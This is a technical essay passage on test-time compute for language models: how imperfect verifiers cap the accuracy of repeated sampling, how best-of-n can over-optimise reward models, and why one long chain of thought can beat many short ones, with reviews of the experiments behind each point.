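When a verifier accepts an attempt, the odds that the attempt is correct rise by a factor of *t*/*f*, the verifier's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. This factor doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so the ceiling on accuracy is lowest for problems the model rarely solves, which are the ones where people most want repeated sampling. If the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 1% of incorrect ones, the ceiling is 84% on a problem with a 5% success rate, but only 9% on one with a 0.1% success rate. Reaching 99% on a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries requires a false positive rate of about one in 10,000.

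*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) reaches an equivalent result by a different method. It measures how far sampling with an imperfect verifier falls short of the best possible distribution of answers. When there is no tight limit on how far that distribution may depart from the model's own, subtracting the shortfall from the best possible accuracy leaves exactly *a*/*s*. Sampling until the verifier accepts an answer takes 1/*s* attempts on average. In the example above, that is 20 attempts with no false positives and about ten with a 5% false-positive rate. The worse verifier makes the process look more efficient because it often accepts a wrong answer early.

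Small experiments can also hide the ceiling. Iyengar proves that over *N* attempts, false positives reduce success by at most *N* times the false positive rate. With a 1% rate and ten attempts, that limit is 10 percentage points, and the loss in the table is only 1.6. The same verifier lowers success by 16 points in the long run, even though it seems almost perfect at ten attempts.

False negatives, where the verifier rejects correct attempts, matter most when attempts are few. Iyengar reanalysed a software agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, using a language model as a judge to accept or reject each proposed fix. With one attempt per issue, returning every fix resolved 32.5% of the issues. Returning only the fixes the judge rated above 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt. With more attempts,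 stricter filtering became worthwhile.

### Proof checkers and answer checkers

A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so its false positive rate is zero, *a* equals *s*, and the ceiling is 100% for any success rate above zero. If it also accepts valid proofs reliably, verified success keeps rising with coverage, and a model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts is useful to anyone who can run enough attempts. The user must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

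Checking a final answer is a much weaker test than checking a proof, even in mathematics. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) used a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model to sample solutions to hard geometry problems. For each of 195 problems where at least one attempt reached the right number, they chose one such solution and asked GPT-5.4 whether its steps followed from the given facts. GPT-5.4 judged 12 derivations supported, 181 refuted and two uncertain. A second model agreed with 33 of the 34 verdicts it checked, and human reviewers agreed with all 20 that they checked.

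Yue and Qu constructed this set for the audit, so its proportions do not give a general rate of faulty reasoning. Most of the 105 grade-school solutions that Brown and colleagues read were valid. The geometry audit still shows that a verifier's error rate can vary greatly depending on what counts as correct. A checker that compares the final number with the answer key is almost always right about the number, but it would have passed 181 apparently faulty derivations if used to test whether the model had proved anything.

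### Weaker models and imperfect tests

Unit tests are less conclusive than proof checkers but more conclusive than opinions. They run the program and give a definite result, but only on the inputs someone thought to include. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines how this limitation affects whether a weak model given many attempts could replace a strong one.

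Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. The original tests served as the verifier and the extended tests as the standard for correctness. The team drew at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then checked how many of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

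Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often. The relationship between model strength and failure rate was nearly linear across several model families. For some weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. That share is the highest accuracy these models can reach by repeated sampling with the original tests, so no number of attempts would let them match GPT-4o.

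The researchers also read ten of the false positives. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. Another solution failed on an empty list. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with particularly poor tests, so the ceiling depends heavily on the quality of each task's tests.

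Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned 1 point, a faulty program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and returning nothing scored 0. They did not penalize extra attempts for the computing they used. Even so, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and with a 4-point penalty it was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models that they plotted.

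The ceiling formula shows why it can be better to stop sampling early. If accepting a correct program gains 1 point and accepting a faulty one loses *c* points, accepting a program that is correct with probability *r* gains *r* − *c*(1 − *r*) points on average. This is positive only when *r* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), or 80% when *c* is 4. In the table above, *r* exceeds 80% for the verifier with 1% false positives but not for the one with 5%. Across a benchmark, the easy tasks soon yield accepted programs, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where accepted programs are more likely to be faulty. After a few attempts, accepting a program loses points on average.

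The best number of attempts is not always low, because it depends on the penalty and the model family. Under this rule, extra attempts do not lower expected success when there is no penalty. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of faulty programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the best number was much higher at low penalties. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference.

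Iyengar revisited these data in October 2026, along with newer sets, and found what looks like the opposite pattern. On HumanEval, the false positive rate *f*, the fraction of wrong programs that passed the original tests, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with single-attempt accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models. Iyengar presents this as a replication of a correlation that Stroebl and colleagues reported, but the ceiling depends on a different fraction, that of passing programs that are wrong.

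A strong model's wrong programs can pass the tests more often than a weak model's, even though a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose a strong model writes correct programs 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong ones pass. About 5% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a weak model is correct 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The accuracy figures are invented, but they show how the two findings fit together. Presumably a strong model's few mistakes are subtle enough to pass simple tests, while many of a weak model's mistakes are obvious.

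Iyengar also tested whether formulas of this kind can predict results at large budgets. With simulated verifiers on MATH and CodeContests, predictions made from 32 attempts per problem were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points for budgets up to 8,192 attempts. A power law fitted to the same attempts was off by 7.6 points because its curve kept rising after success had levelled off. With real tests on CodeContests, the formulas had only a small advantage, with an error of 2.1 points compared with 2.8 for the power law.

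Using more judges does not reliably remove the ceiling either. Iyengar compared one call to a language-model judge, chosen at random from a pool of eight, with a majority vote over nine such calls. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the nine calls improved verified success by 4.8 points at 64 attempts. On MATH-500 they changed it by at most 0.3 points. A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further votes mostly confirmed the same mistake. Voting among judges fails for the same reason as voting among attempts, because it reinforces the majority view even when that view is wrong.

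### Where the missing solutions go

When sampling fails, the model may never have written a correct program, the tests may not have distinguished a correct one from a wrong one, or the selection rule may have picked a wrong program even though the tests did distinguish them. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, measured these three failures separately on code.

They first ran the loop with the tests supplied with each benchmark, then with tests the model wrote itself. When using the model's tests, they chose among programs with CodeT, which looks for groups of programs that agree with one another and pass many of the tests. They used a separate set of hidden tests to check whether the chosen program was correct. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weights model from Alibaba.

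| Benchmark | One attempt | 50 attempts, model's own tests | 50 attempts, supplied tests | Coverage at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 69.6% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 82.6% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 76.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.3% | 28.0% | 33.7% | 37.1% |

On BigCodeBench, which tests programs that call many software libraries, selecting samples with the supplied tests raised the score by 19.9 points over a single attempt, and selecting with the model's own tests raised it by 8.3. Coverage shows that perfect selection would have raised it by 29. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive programming problems, selecting with the supplied tests achieved most of the possible gain, but coverage was low.

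Galanti and colleagues raised the number of attempts to 500 to find out where choosing programs with the model's own tests fell short. They recorded which tests each program passed and failed, and called this pattern the program's signature. If a correct and a wrong program have the same signature, no rule based only on those test results can tell them apart. They therefore calculated how well a perfect rule could do if it saw only the signatures. The gap between CodeT and this perfect rule is the loss due to the selection rule, and the gap between the perfect rule and coverage is the loss due to the tests. Problems with no correct program are the loss due to generation.

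The selection rule reduced the score by 4.3 to 7.7 points, depending on the benchmark. The tests reduced it by 5.4 to 18.6 points and were the main limitation on BigCodeBench, where many correct and incorrect programs gave identical results. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the problems had no correct program among the 500 attempts, so neither better tests nor a better rule could have solved them. A flat curve could therefore reflect a failure in selection, testing or generation, and only a failure in generation concerns the model's ability to produce a solution.

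### Scores, and how best-of-n can get worse

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no. A reward model, for example, is a network trained to predict the rating an output would get from people or an answer key. With many attempts, the success of best-of-n depends on whether the highest-scoring outputs are correct.

Iyengar gives a formula for this case too. Sort the possible scores into bands. Let *r_b* be the share of attempts that score in band *b*, *c_b* the share that score in band *b* and are correct, and *R_b* the share that score in band *b* or lower. The highest of *N* scores falls in band *b* with probability *R_b*^*N* − *R*_{*b*−1}^*N*, so best-of-n succeeds with probability

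$$\sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right)\frac{c_b}{r_b}.$$

As *N* grows, the selected answer nearly always comes from the top band of scores. A reward model might work well on most attempts but give very high scores to a rare kind of wrong answer, perhaps one written in a very confident style.

| Score | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% |
| High | 25% | 4% |
| Very high | 0.1% | 0.9% |

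A single attempt is right 45% of the time. With ten attempts, best-of-n usually finds one with a high score and succeeds 77% of the time. With 100 attempts, it will probably find one of the rare wrong answers that score very high, and success falls to 38%. As the number of attempts grows further, success approaches 10%, the share of attempts in the top scoring band that are correct.

Best-of-n sampling can do worse than a single attempt if it over-optimises a reward model. As more samples are drawn, the selected answer has a higher score, but past some point the extra selection favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. Stroebl and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2022), who analysed how optimising against a stand-in reward model can lower true performance. This differs from the false-positive ceiling, where extra attempts stop helping but do not lower the chance of success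 on a problem.

Whether this happens depends on the scorer and the kind of problem. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines scores from many reward models and judges, on attempts by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, returning the attempt with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy with 4 to 64 attempts, well above the 81% from selection by judges. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per attempt.

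One advantage of scores over fixed tests is that the user can move the threshold. At the same threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is what chance would give. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong.

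### A gain with an outside verifier partly measures the verifier

The false-positive table uses the same model throughout. Its gain from 100 attempts is 94 points with a perfect verifier, 79 with a 1% false-positive rate and 46 with a 5% rate. These differences come from the verifier, but someone who saw only the gains might attribute them to large differences in model ability.

Yoshiyama and colleagues varied only the verifier on programming problems that Qwen3-8B solved in some attempts, but in fewer than 70%. The weakest verifier accepted every program, others rejected 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, and the strongest used the complete official tests. Drawing more attempts helped mainly when the verifier was strong enough to reject wrong programs. Rewriting the prompt in response to passes and failures gained nothing when the verifier accepted everything.

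Their own method does not need a verifier for the target problem. The model invents related practice problems, a Python interpreter checks its solutions, and training on the results updates its weights. This raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. The gain comes from further training, not from choosing among samples, and it was close to zero on problems that the model originally solved in at most 10% of attempts.

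When a model does much better with many attempts and a test suite, we learn that it sometimes writes correct programs and that we can often use the tests to find them. This affects what the system can do, but it doesn't require the model to compare one program with another.

### When the model judges its own attempts

When the same model also acts as the verifier, sampling can show whether it can tell its correct attempts from its wrong ones, in addition to how often it succeeds.

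By the ceiling formula, choosing among accepted attempts beats a random attempt in the long run only if *a*/*s* is greater than *p*. Since *a* is *tp*, *t* must be greater than *s*. Since *s* is an average of *t* and *f*, weighted by the shares of correct and wrong attempts, *t* must also be greater than *f*. A model that accepts correct and wrong attempts at the same rate gains nothing from its own verdicts, however many attempts it judges. A reliable gain therefore shows that the model's verdicts contain information about which attempts are correct.

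The loop compares attempts at the same problem, so the model also cannot get this gain just by recognising easy problems, as judges often do. In the SWE-bench data, Iyengar found that a task's average judge score correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved it. Pooling scores across tasks made the judge look better at separating good fixes from bad ones than it was within a single task.

The code experiment by Galanti and colleagues comes close to testing self-evaluation. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote both the programs and the tests, and its accuracy on BigCodeBench rose from 47.9% to 56.2%. But the interpreter ran the tests, and CodeT also used agreement among the programs. Agreement can raise accuracy without any judgement by the model, as majority voting does. A cleaner experiment would have the model judge each attempt separately, then compare the result with a vote on the same attempts.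 Galanti and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kwok and colleagues in which a language model scores and ranks its own attempts directly.

The size of the gain also does not measure how well a model evaluates. On BigCodeBench, selection with self-written tests raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder by 8.4 points, from 41.3% to 49.7%, and the 32-billion-parameter version by 6.1 points, from 56.6% to 62.7%. Coverage, which limits what selection can achieve, was about 75.5% for both. The larger model finished closer to that limit but gained less because it started higher and had less room to improve.

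The evaluation may also be shallow. If 40% of a model's attempts are correct, 40% are complete but wrong, and 20% break off before reaching an answer, a judge that rejects only the unfinished attempts raises accuracy from 40% to 50% without assessing any of the reasoning. To show deeper evaluation, researchers would need to have the model choose among complete, fluent attempts that differ only in whether the reasoning is sound.

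Even a deep evaluation is only one component of search. The sampling loop still does the rest, whether or not the model and the loop together should count as one searcher. Within a single attempt, the model may write straight through to an answer without considering another, even if it would reject that answer when asked to judge it. Being able to evaluate answers makes internal search more plausible, since the model could use the same judgement to drop a bad approach partway through. Finding out whether it does requires looking at what happens as a single chain of reasoning gets longer.

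## What a longer chain can compute that many short ones cannot

Parallel sampling gives a model more attempts at a problem but doesn't make any attempt longer. If a problem needs more sequential steps than a short attempt allows, every short attempt ends in a guess, and sampling more of them only produces more guesses. Such problems exist, and on them one long chain can beat an enormous number of short ones. This advantage comes from the extra sequential steps, which need not involve any search.

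### The depth of one forward pass

With enough processors, adding eight numbers has a serial depth, or number of consecutive steps, of three. The first step adds four pairs at once, the second adds the four results in two pairs, and the third adds the last pair. Sixteen numbers take four steps. Most of a transformer's work consists of sums like these, and a great many of them run in parallel, so a forward pass does an enormous amount of arithmetic in fairly few consecutive steps.

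Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted these steps for Google's Gemma 3 models. They found that the 27-billion-parameter model, at its maximum input length, can perform at most 11,662 elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, one after another between reading the text and producing a token. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to that limit, and a harder question adds none.

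Each token the model writes gives it another full pass through its layers. The token carries little information to the next pass, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 150,000, but the model can repeat this step with every token it writes.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers. The model can read 32,768 tokens in 96 consecutive steps, one per layer, because it processes all the tokens together. Writing the same number of tokens takes 3,145,728 consecutive steps, because each token has to wait for the one before. By the same arithmetic, each of a hundred 1,000-token attempts has at most 96,000 consecutive steps, while a single 100,000-token attempt, which uses the same total number of tokens, has 9.6 million.

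Some newer designs loosen the limit by passing hidden activations through the same layers repeatedly. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) mention reports that OpenAI's Astra may do this, although the company's chief scientist puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Problems that outgrow a fixed depth

A problem belongs to the complexity class TC0 if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input size. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, but the number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input size. Each gate does a simple operation, such as checking whether all or most of its inputs are 1. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC0. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only TC0 problems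 in one forward pass.

Suppose a model is given a list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five cups on a table, and must work out where every cup ends up. Theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable width can do this for lists of every length, which would put the task outside the complexity class TC0. A model that writes down the arrangement after each shuffle avoids this difficulty, because it needs only the current arrangement and one small update to produce each new line.

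*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain with many short ones on a problem of this kind. The model receives a starting point, two targets and a list of links between numbered points. Exactly one target is connected to the starting point, and the model has to name it, so a random guess is right half the time.

They prove that some transformer can solve every such problem with a single chain whose length is at most a fixed power of *n*, the number of points. But if each chain is limited to any fixed length, say 50 tokens, and the number of chains grows as any fixed power of *n*, the accuracy of a majority vote on the hardest graphs is at most one half plus an amount that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

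The proof treats the whole sampling loop as one circuit. A forward pass is a TC0 computation. Fifty passes in a row are 50 times as deep, but the depth still doesn't grow with the size of the input. Running many chains side by side makes the circuit wider without making it deeper, and the vote adds a single majority gate. The random draws don't help either, because a circuit can have a well-chosen set of draws built in. So if the vote did reliably better than chance on every graph, a TC0 circuit could solve the connectivity problem.

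That would contradict the standard assumption that L ⊄ TC0. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Connectivity is among the hardest problems in L, and most theorists believe that TC0 circuits can't solve it, but nobody has proved this.

The result covers only an extreme case, since it compares chains of fixed length with chains that grow with the graph and applies to the worst graphs, not typical ones. It shows that some weights would let the longer chains solve the problem, but not that training would find them.

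### Two paths and a row of junctions

To study chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler model of reasoning. Each step looks up one point and returns the points it links to. The number of lookups stands in for the length of the chain. They assume that a transformer of fixed depth can follow only a few links before it has to write something down. They support this assumption with earlier theory and their own experiments, but say they have no proof of it.

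Their simplest graph consists of two separate paths with *L* points each. The start is at one end of a path, and the two targets are at the other end of that path and at one end of the second path. Walking from the start shows which target is connected to it in *L* − 1 lookups. Any method that uses (*L* − 2)/2 lookups or fewer is right with probability exactly one half.

When the two paths are laid side by side, there are *L* − 1 gaps between neighbouring positions, and one lookup gives information about at most two of them. After (*L* − 2)/2 lookups, at least one gap remains where the reasoner has seen neither path cross. The paths are equally likely to run straight on there or swap sides. A swap would change the answer, so the reasoner can do no better than guess. With 100 points per path, 99 lookups are enough to be certain of the answer, while 49 leave it at even odds. If each run takes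 49 steps along the path and then guesses, a vote among a million runs is still right only half the time.

On this graph, a short run fails because it can't reach the target at all. The bridge graph shows that short runs can fail even when they have enough steps to arrive. It is a row of *d* segments. In each segment a short route of *l* steps and a long route of 2*l* steps lead to the next junction, and they look alike until the reasoner has walked *l* steps. The reasoner must begin at the start and can look up only points it has already seen. The shortest way to the target takes *ld* steps, but wrong turns raise the average to at least 1.5*ld*. For any *δ* between 0 and 1, a run with at most (1 − *δ*) × 1.5*ld* lookups has

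$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + e^{-\frac{3}{4}\delta^2 d}.$$

The advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as segments are added, so a vote needs exponentially more runs. But a single run with slightly more than 2*ld* lookups, only about a third more than the number at which voting becomes impractical, almost always succeeds when *d* is large.

Suppose there are 20 segments, and each run has an even chance of taking the short route in each segment and just enough lookups for the shortest path. About one run in a million reaches the end, and the rest guess. If a checker can recognise a run that reached the end, about 425,000 runs are enough for an accuracy of two thirds. Voting requires about 200 billion runs, because the few informed votes have to outweigh the noise from the guesses.

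### What trained models did

Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs that also had dead ends. Some models learned from chains that listed only the shortest path, and others from chains that showed a depth-first exploration, which follows one branch as far as it goes, then returns to the last junction and tries another. All the models saw the same number of training tokens.

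On graphs of depth five, the models trained on exploration always wrote a valid route of discovery from the start to a target, while those trained on shortest paths never did, because they could not tell which branch at a junction was the short one. On shallower graphs, the shortest-path models succeeded about as often as random choices at each junction would. At depth five, random choices give the shortest path 1 time in 768. A third group, trained on direct paths that were not always the shortest, succeeded 11% of the time, compared with about 4% by chance, because they sometimes recovered from a wrong turn.

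Drawing more samples from the models trained on short chains helped only as much as independent guesses would, so the number of samples needed to match one long chain grew exponentially with the depth of the graphs. The exploring model also did better with one longer chain than with several shorter ones at every total token count tested.

Shallower networks need chains that write out more of the steps. The exploration chains listed each point on the model's first visit and left out the walk back from a dead end. Two-layer transformers trained on these chains failed on the deeper graphs, but they succeeded when the chains also included every step of the walk back. The four-layer models could apparently work out where to resume without writing it down.

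Mirtaheri and colleagues also took a model trained on direct paths, had it generate chains, and trained it further on those that reached a target by a valid route. On graphs of depth three, four rounds of this raised the share of valid chains from 21% to 92%. The chains became longer and included backtracking, which none of the original examples contained.

They also tested full-sized language models on a smaller bridge graph with two segments and no dead ends. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weights reasoning model from 2025, write chains of 4,096 tokens about 32 randomly numbered versions of the graph. They cut each chain at various points and made the model answer from what it had written so far. The model did no better than guessing without a chain but was highly accurate with a long one. Voting over up to 64 chains helped little until each chain had roughly 1,000 tokens.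 Qwen3-32B and s1-32B, two other open-weights models, behaved similarly.

The figure of 1,000 tokens is a poor measure of how many steps the problem needs, because the model used many of them to describe a general approach before it began to follow any links. If told it had only 300 tokens, it might have skipped that description.

### How far the theory reaches

In their Serial Scaling Hypothesis, Liu and colleagues propose that progress on many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decisions over time, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing.

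Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, a larger class than TC0. In TC, the depth of a circuit may grow with the size of the input, but only very slowly, as a power of its logarithm. The connectivity problem is not inherently serial by this standard, since circuits of logarithmic depth can solve it. Their standard example of an inherently serial problem is the circuit value problem, where the task is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates given its inputs. The obvious method works through the gates in order, because each gate needs the results of earlier ones, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. They argue that school mathematics problems have a similar structure, with quantities that depend on other quantities.

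They also describe three limits of the argument. It assumes that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps lie outside TC, which is widely believed but unproven. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method might still solve most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation. For extremely hard problems, such as finding the best of exponentially many combinations, the total work may matter more than the number of consecutive steps.

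Search needs a long sequence of steps only when the result of one trial determines what to try next. Trying many candidates and keeping the one that works is also a search, but it is among the easiest computations to run in parallel. For example, opening a four-digit lock by brute force can take up to 10,000 tries, but 10,000 people with identical locks could each try one code at the same time.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

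*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested sequential reasoning on a task that required no search. Each model had a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The list of words was a complete plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

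Several large models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3, could not reliably add more than about six numbers when they had to answer immediately. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

The researchers then tested whether voting could match this gain. They had Gemma 3 12B answer directly many times in each turn, using as many tokens in total as its chain of thought would have, and took the most common total. Voting improved accuracy only slightly and fell well short of the chain of thought. Sinha and colleagues call their evidence on voting preliminary, but the comparison is useful because it holds the number of tokens constant on a task that doesn't require the model to find a plan.

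As Sinha and colleagues point out, the theory of TC0 can't explain this result, because adding a list of numbers is in TC0 and a transformer could in principle do it in one pass. They therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrix multiplications, which theorists believe lie outside TC0. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, and written reasoning again helped a great deal. But multiplying two small matrices takes a small, fixed number of steps, so this failure isn't due to a theoretical limit either. Gemma 3 27B can perform thousands of consecutive operations in a forward pass, yet it fails after about six additions. A model can learn to do far less in one pass than its depth allows, and a chain of thought helps with that shortfall too.

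### Needing many steps is different from searching

These results show that a long chain can do serial computation that short chains can't replace. That computation need not be search, because many tasks require a long sequence of steps but involve no alternatives to compare.

| Task | Many steps in order | Alternatives to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Following one of two separate paths | Yes | No |
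| Tracking five shuffled cups | Yes | No |
| Long multiplication by the school method | Yes | No |
| Trying every code on a four-digit lock | No | Yes |
| Exploring a graph with junctions and dead ends | Yes | Yes |

On the two-path graph, the start has one neighbour and every later point has one unvisited neighbour, so the walker never has a choice to make. Yet a long chain is certain to succeed on this graph, and a chain half as long is useless. A system that can't search would gain from a longer chain just as surely as one that can, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the gain is no evidence of search.

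Where there are junctions, however, a reasoner that enters a dead end has to notice that the branch has failed, return, and choose another. This fits the definition of search, since the branches are alternatives, reaching the target is the criterion, and the reasoner abandons branches that don't meet it. The small models trained on depth-first exploration therefore search in their written chains, even though they follow a fixed procedure learned from examples.

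The evidence for this comes from the chains themselves and from the design of the task. Mirtaheri and colleagues could calculate how often a walker who never turns back would succeed by luck, so they could see that the exploring models were doing something else. A plot of accuracy against chain length would not have been enough to show this, because the three large models' curves followed much the same trend on two-path graphs as on bridge graphs, although only one of the two kinds has junctions.

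A model could succeed even on a graph full of junctions without trying out any routes. It could go through the list of links in order and keep a record of which points are connected, merging two groups whenever a link joins them. At the end it would check which target is in the same group as the start. This method takes many steps and always gives the right answer. We can tell which method a model used only by reading its chain, and only if the chain reflects what the model actually did.

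### Other reasons a longer chain can help

The most general explanation is that a longer chain can store more intermediate results. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) describes a computation as a diagram in which each result depends on earlier ones. It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a transformer can carry out such a computation by writing one result at a time. Its attention layers fetch the earlier results from the text, the next part of the network combines them, and the new result becomes the next token. For example, to multiply 47 by 86, a model can write 282 for 47 × 6 and 3,760 for 47 × 80, then read both back and add them to get 4,042. The number of steps grows with the number of results, and each step has only one correct outcome.

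A longer chain can also help a model use more of what it knows. A model asked who was king of Britain when the author of *Middlemarch* was born might first write that the author was George Eliot, then that Eliot was born in 1819, and then that the king was George III, with each fact helping it recall the next. If it had to answer at once, it might know all three facts and still fail to connect them. Liu and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with methods, and that models learn both quick rules of thumb and slower, more general procedures but fall back on the rules of thumb when they have too little room to reason.

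Reasoning at length can also limit the damage from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns and measured how accurately models updated the total at the hundredth turn. Models made more new errors when the record contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their chains did not refer back to the earlier answers, so the models seem to have avoided the problem by working afresh instead of finding and correcting the errors.

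Correcting errors within a chain is harder to classify. A model that checks a sum, finds an error and adds the same numbers again is repairing one calculation. If it concludes that its whole approach has failed and tries a different one, it is doing a small search, because it has evaluated one alternative and selected another. Being able to look back does not guarantee a gain, and *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cites several studies in which having a model revise its earlier answers often brought no benefit.

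## Whether longer reasoning gains by searching

Two comparisons of sequential reasoning with parallel sampling reached seemingly contradictory results, which can both be true because the two teams extended the reasoning in different ways. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, lengthened the reasoning before the model gave any answer. They found that one long chain of thought almost always beat a vote among shorter chains that used the same total number of tokens. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, let the model finish, showed it its answer and asked for a new one, which we can call re-answering. They found that independent solutions beat the same number of solutions produced one after another.

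### Lengthening one chain and asking for another answer

Aggarwal and Welleck used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for the length given in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1 point, and missing the given length by 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 0.3. On four sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the length, up to 3,600 tokens.

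One of their examples shows how a longer chain can help without any search. The problem asks for the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. With 512 tokens, the model reduced it to the square root of 104,976 + 186,624, but gave the sum as 391,600 instead of 291,600 and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it added the numbers correctly, confirmed that 54² is 2,916, and answered 540. Both chains reached the same square root, so the longer one did not succeed by finding a better approach.

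The model's vocabulary supports the same conclusion. Relative to length, words for checking and self-correction were about twice as common in chains of 4,096 tokens as in chains of 512, while most words for exploring alternatives, though not "alternatively", became rarer. The longer chains may well have considered more alternatives in total, since they were eight times as long, but checking grew faster than exploring.

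Gu and colleagues tested models that already reasoned for as long as they needed, including Qwen3 models, smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, they compared a vote among independent solutions with the last solution in a series of up to eight, where the model saw either the previous solution or all previous ones before writing the next. On 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the parallel method returned the program that passed the most tests instead of taking a vote. Some tests came with the problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the others.

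Parallel sampling did better on both benchmarks. On AIME, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems in its previous answer, which sometimes lowered the accuracy of the Qwen3 models. Showing the model only its latest solution also worked slightly better than showing it all of them.

The two teams also measured computation differently. Aggarwal and Welleck matched the number of tokens, while Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions. Models reasoned for much less time when they could see an earlier solution, so eight solutions in a series used less computation than eight independent ones. Re-answering also discards most of what makes a long chain useful, because the software usually passed on only the finished solutions, or at most a summary of the reasoning, and the next attempt could not resume the earlier chain where it stopped.

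### Why models gain little from seeing their earlier answers

Gu and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the advantage of parallel sampling. It uses a vote or tests to select a solution, needs a shorter input, and may explore more because its attempts don't depend on each other.

To test the effect of selection, they applied the same voting and testing to the series of solutions. On AIME, voting made the results steadier but no better. On LiveCodeBench, selecting by tests narrowed the gap but did not close it. It helped because some series had begun with a correct program and later replaced it with a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, the gap remained or grew, so the series must have contained correct solutions to fewer problems than the parallel samples did.

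To test the effect of input length, they placed irrelevant code files in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems per attempt without these files, and between 61.2% and 63.2% with 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code. When the best of eight attempts was selected using the full set of tests, accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 79.6%, with no downward trend. A long input alone therefore does not explain why re-answering did worse.

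The amount of exploration did change. In series where Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its earlier programs, its reasoning shrank to under 2,000 tokens on average, even though nobody had set a limit. To measure how much the solutions varied, Gu and colleagues used embedding models, which turn similar texts into similar lists of numbers. The table gives the average similarity between solutions to the same problem (the maximum is 1).

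| Model and task | Independent solutions | Sees the last solution | Sees all earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, programming | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
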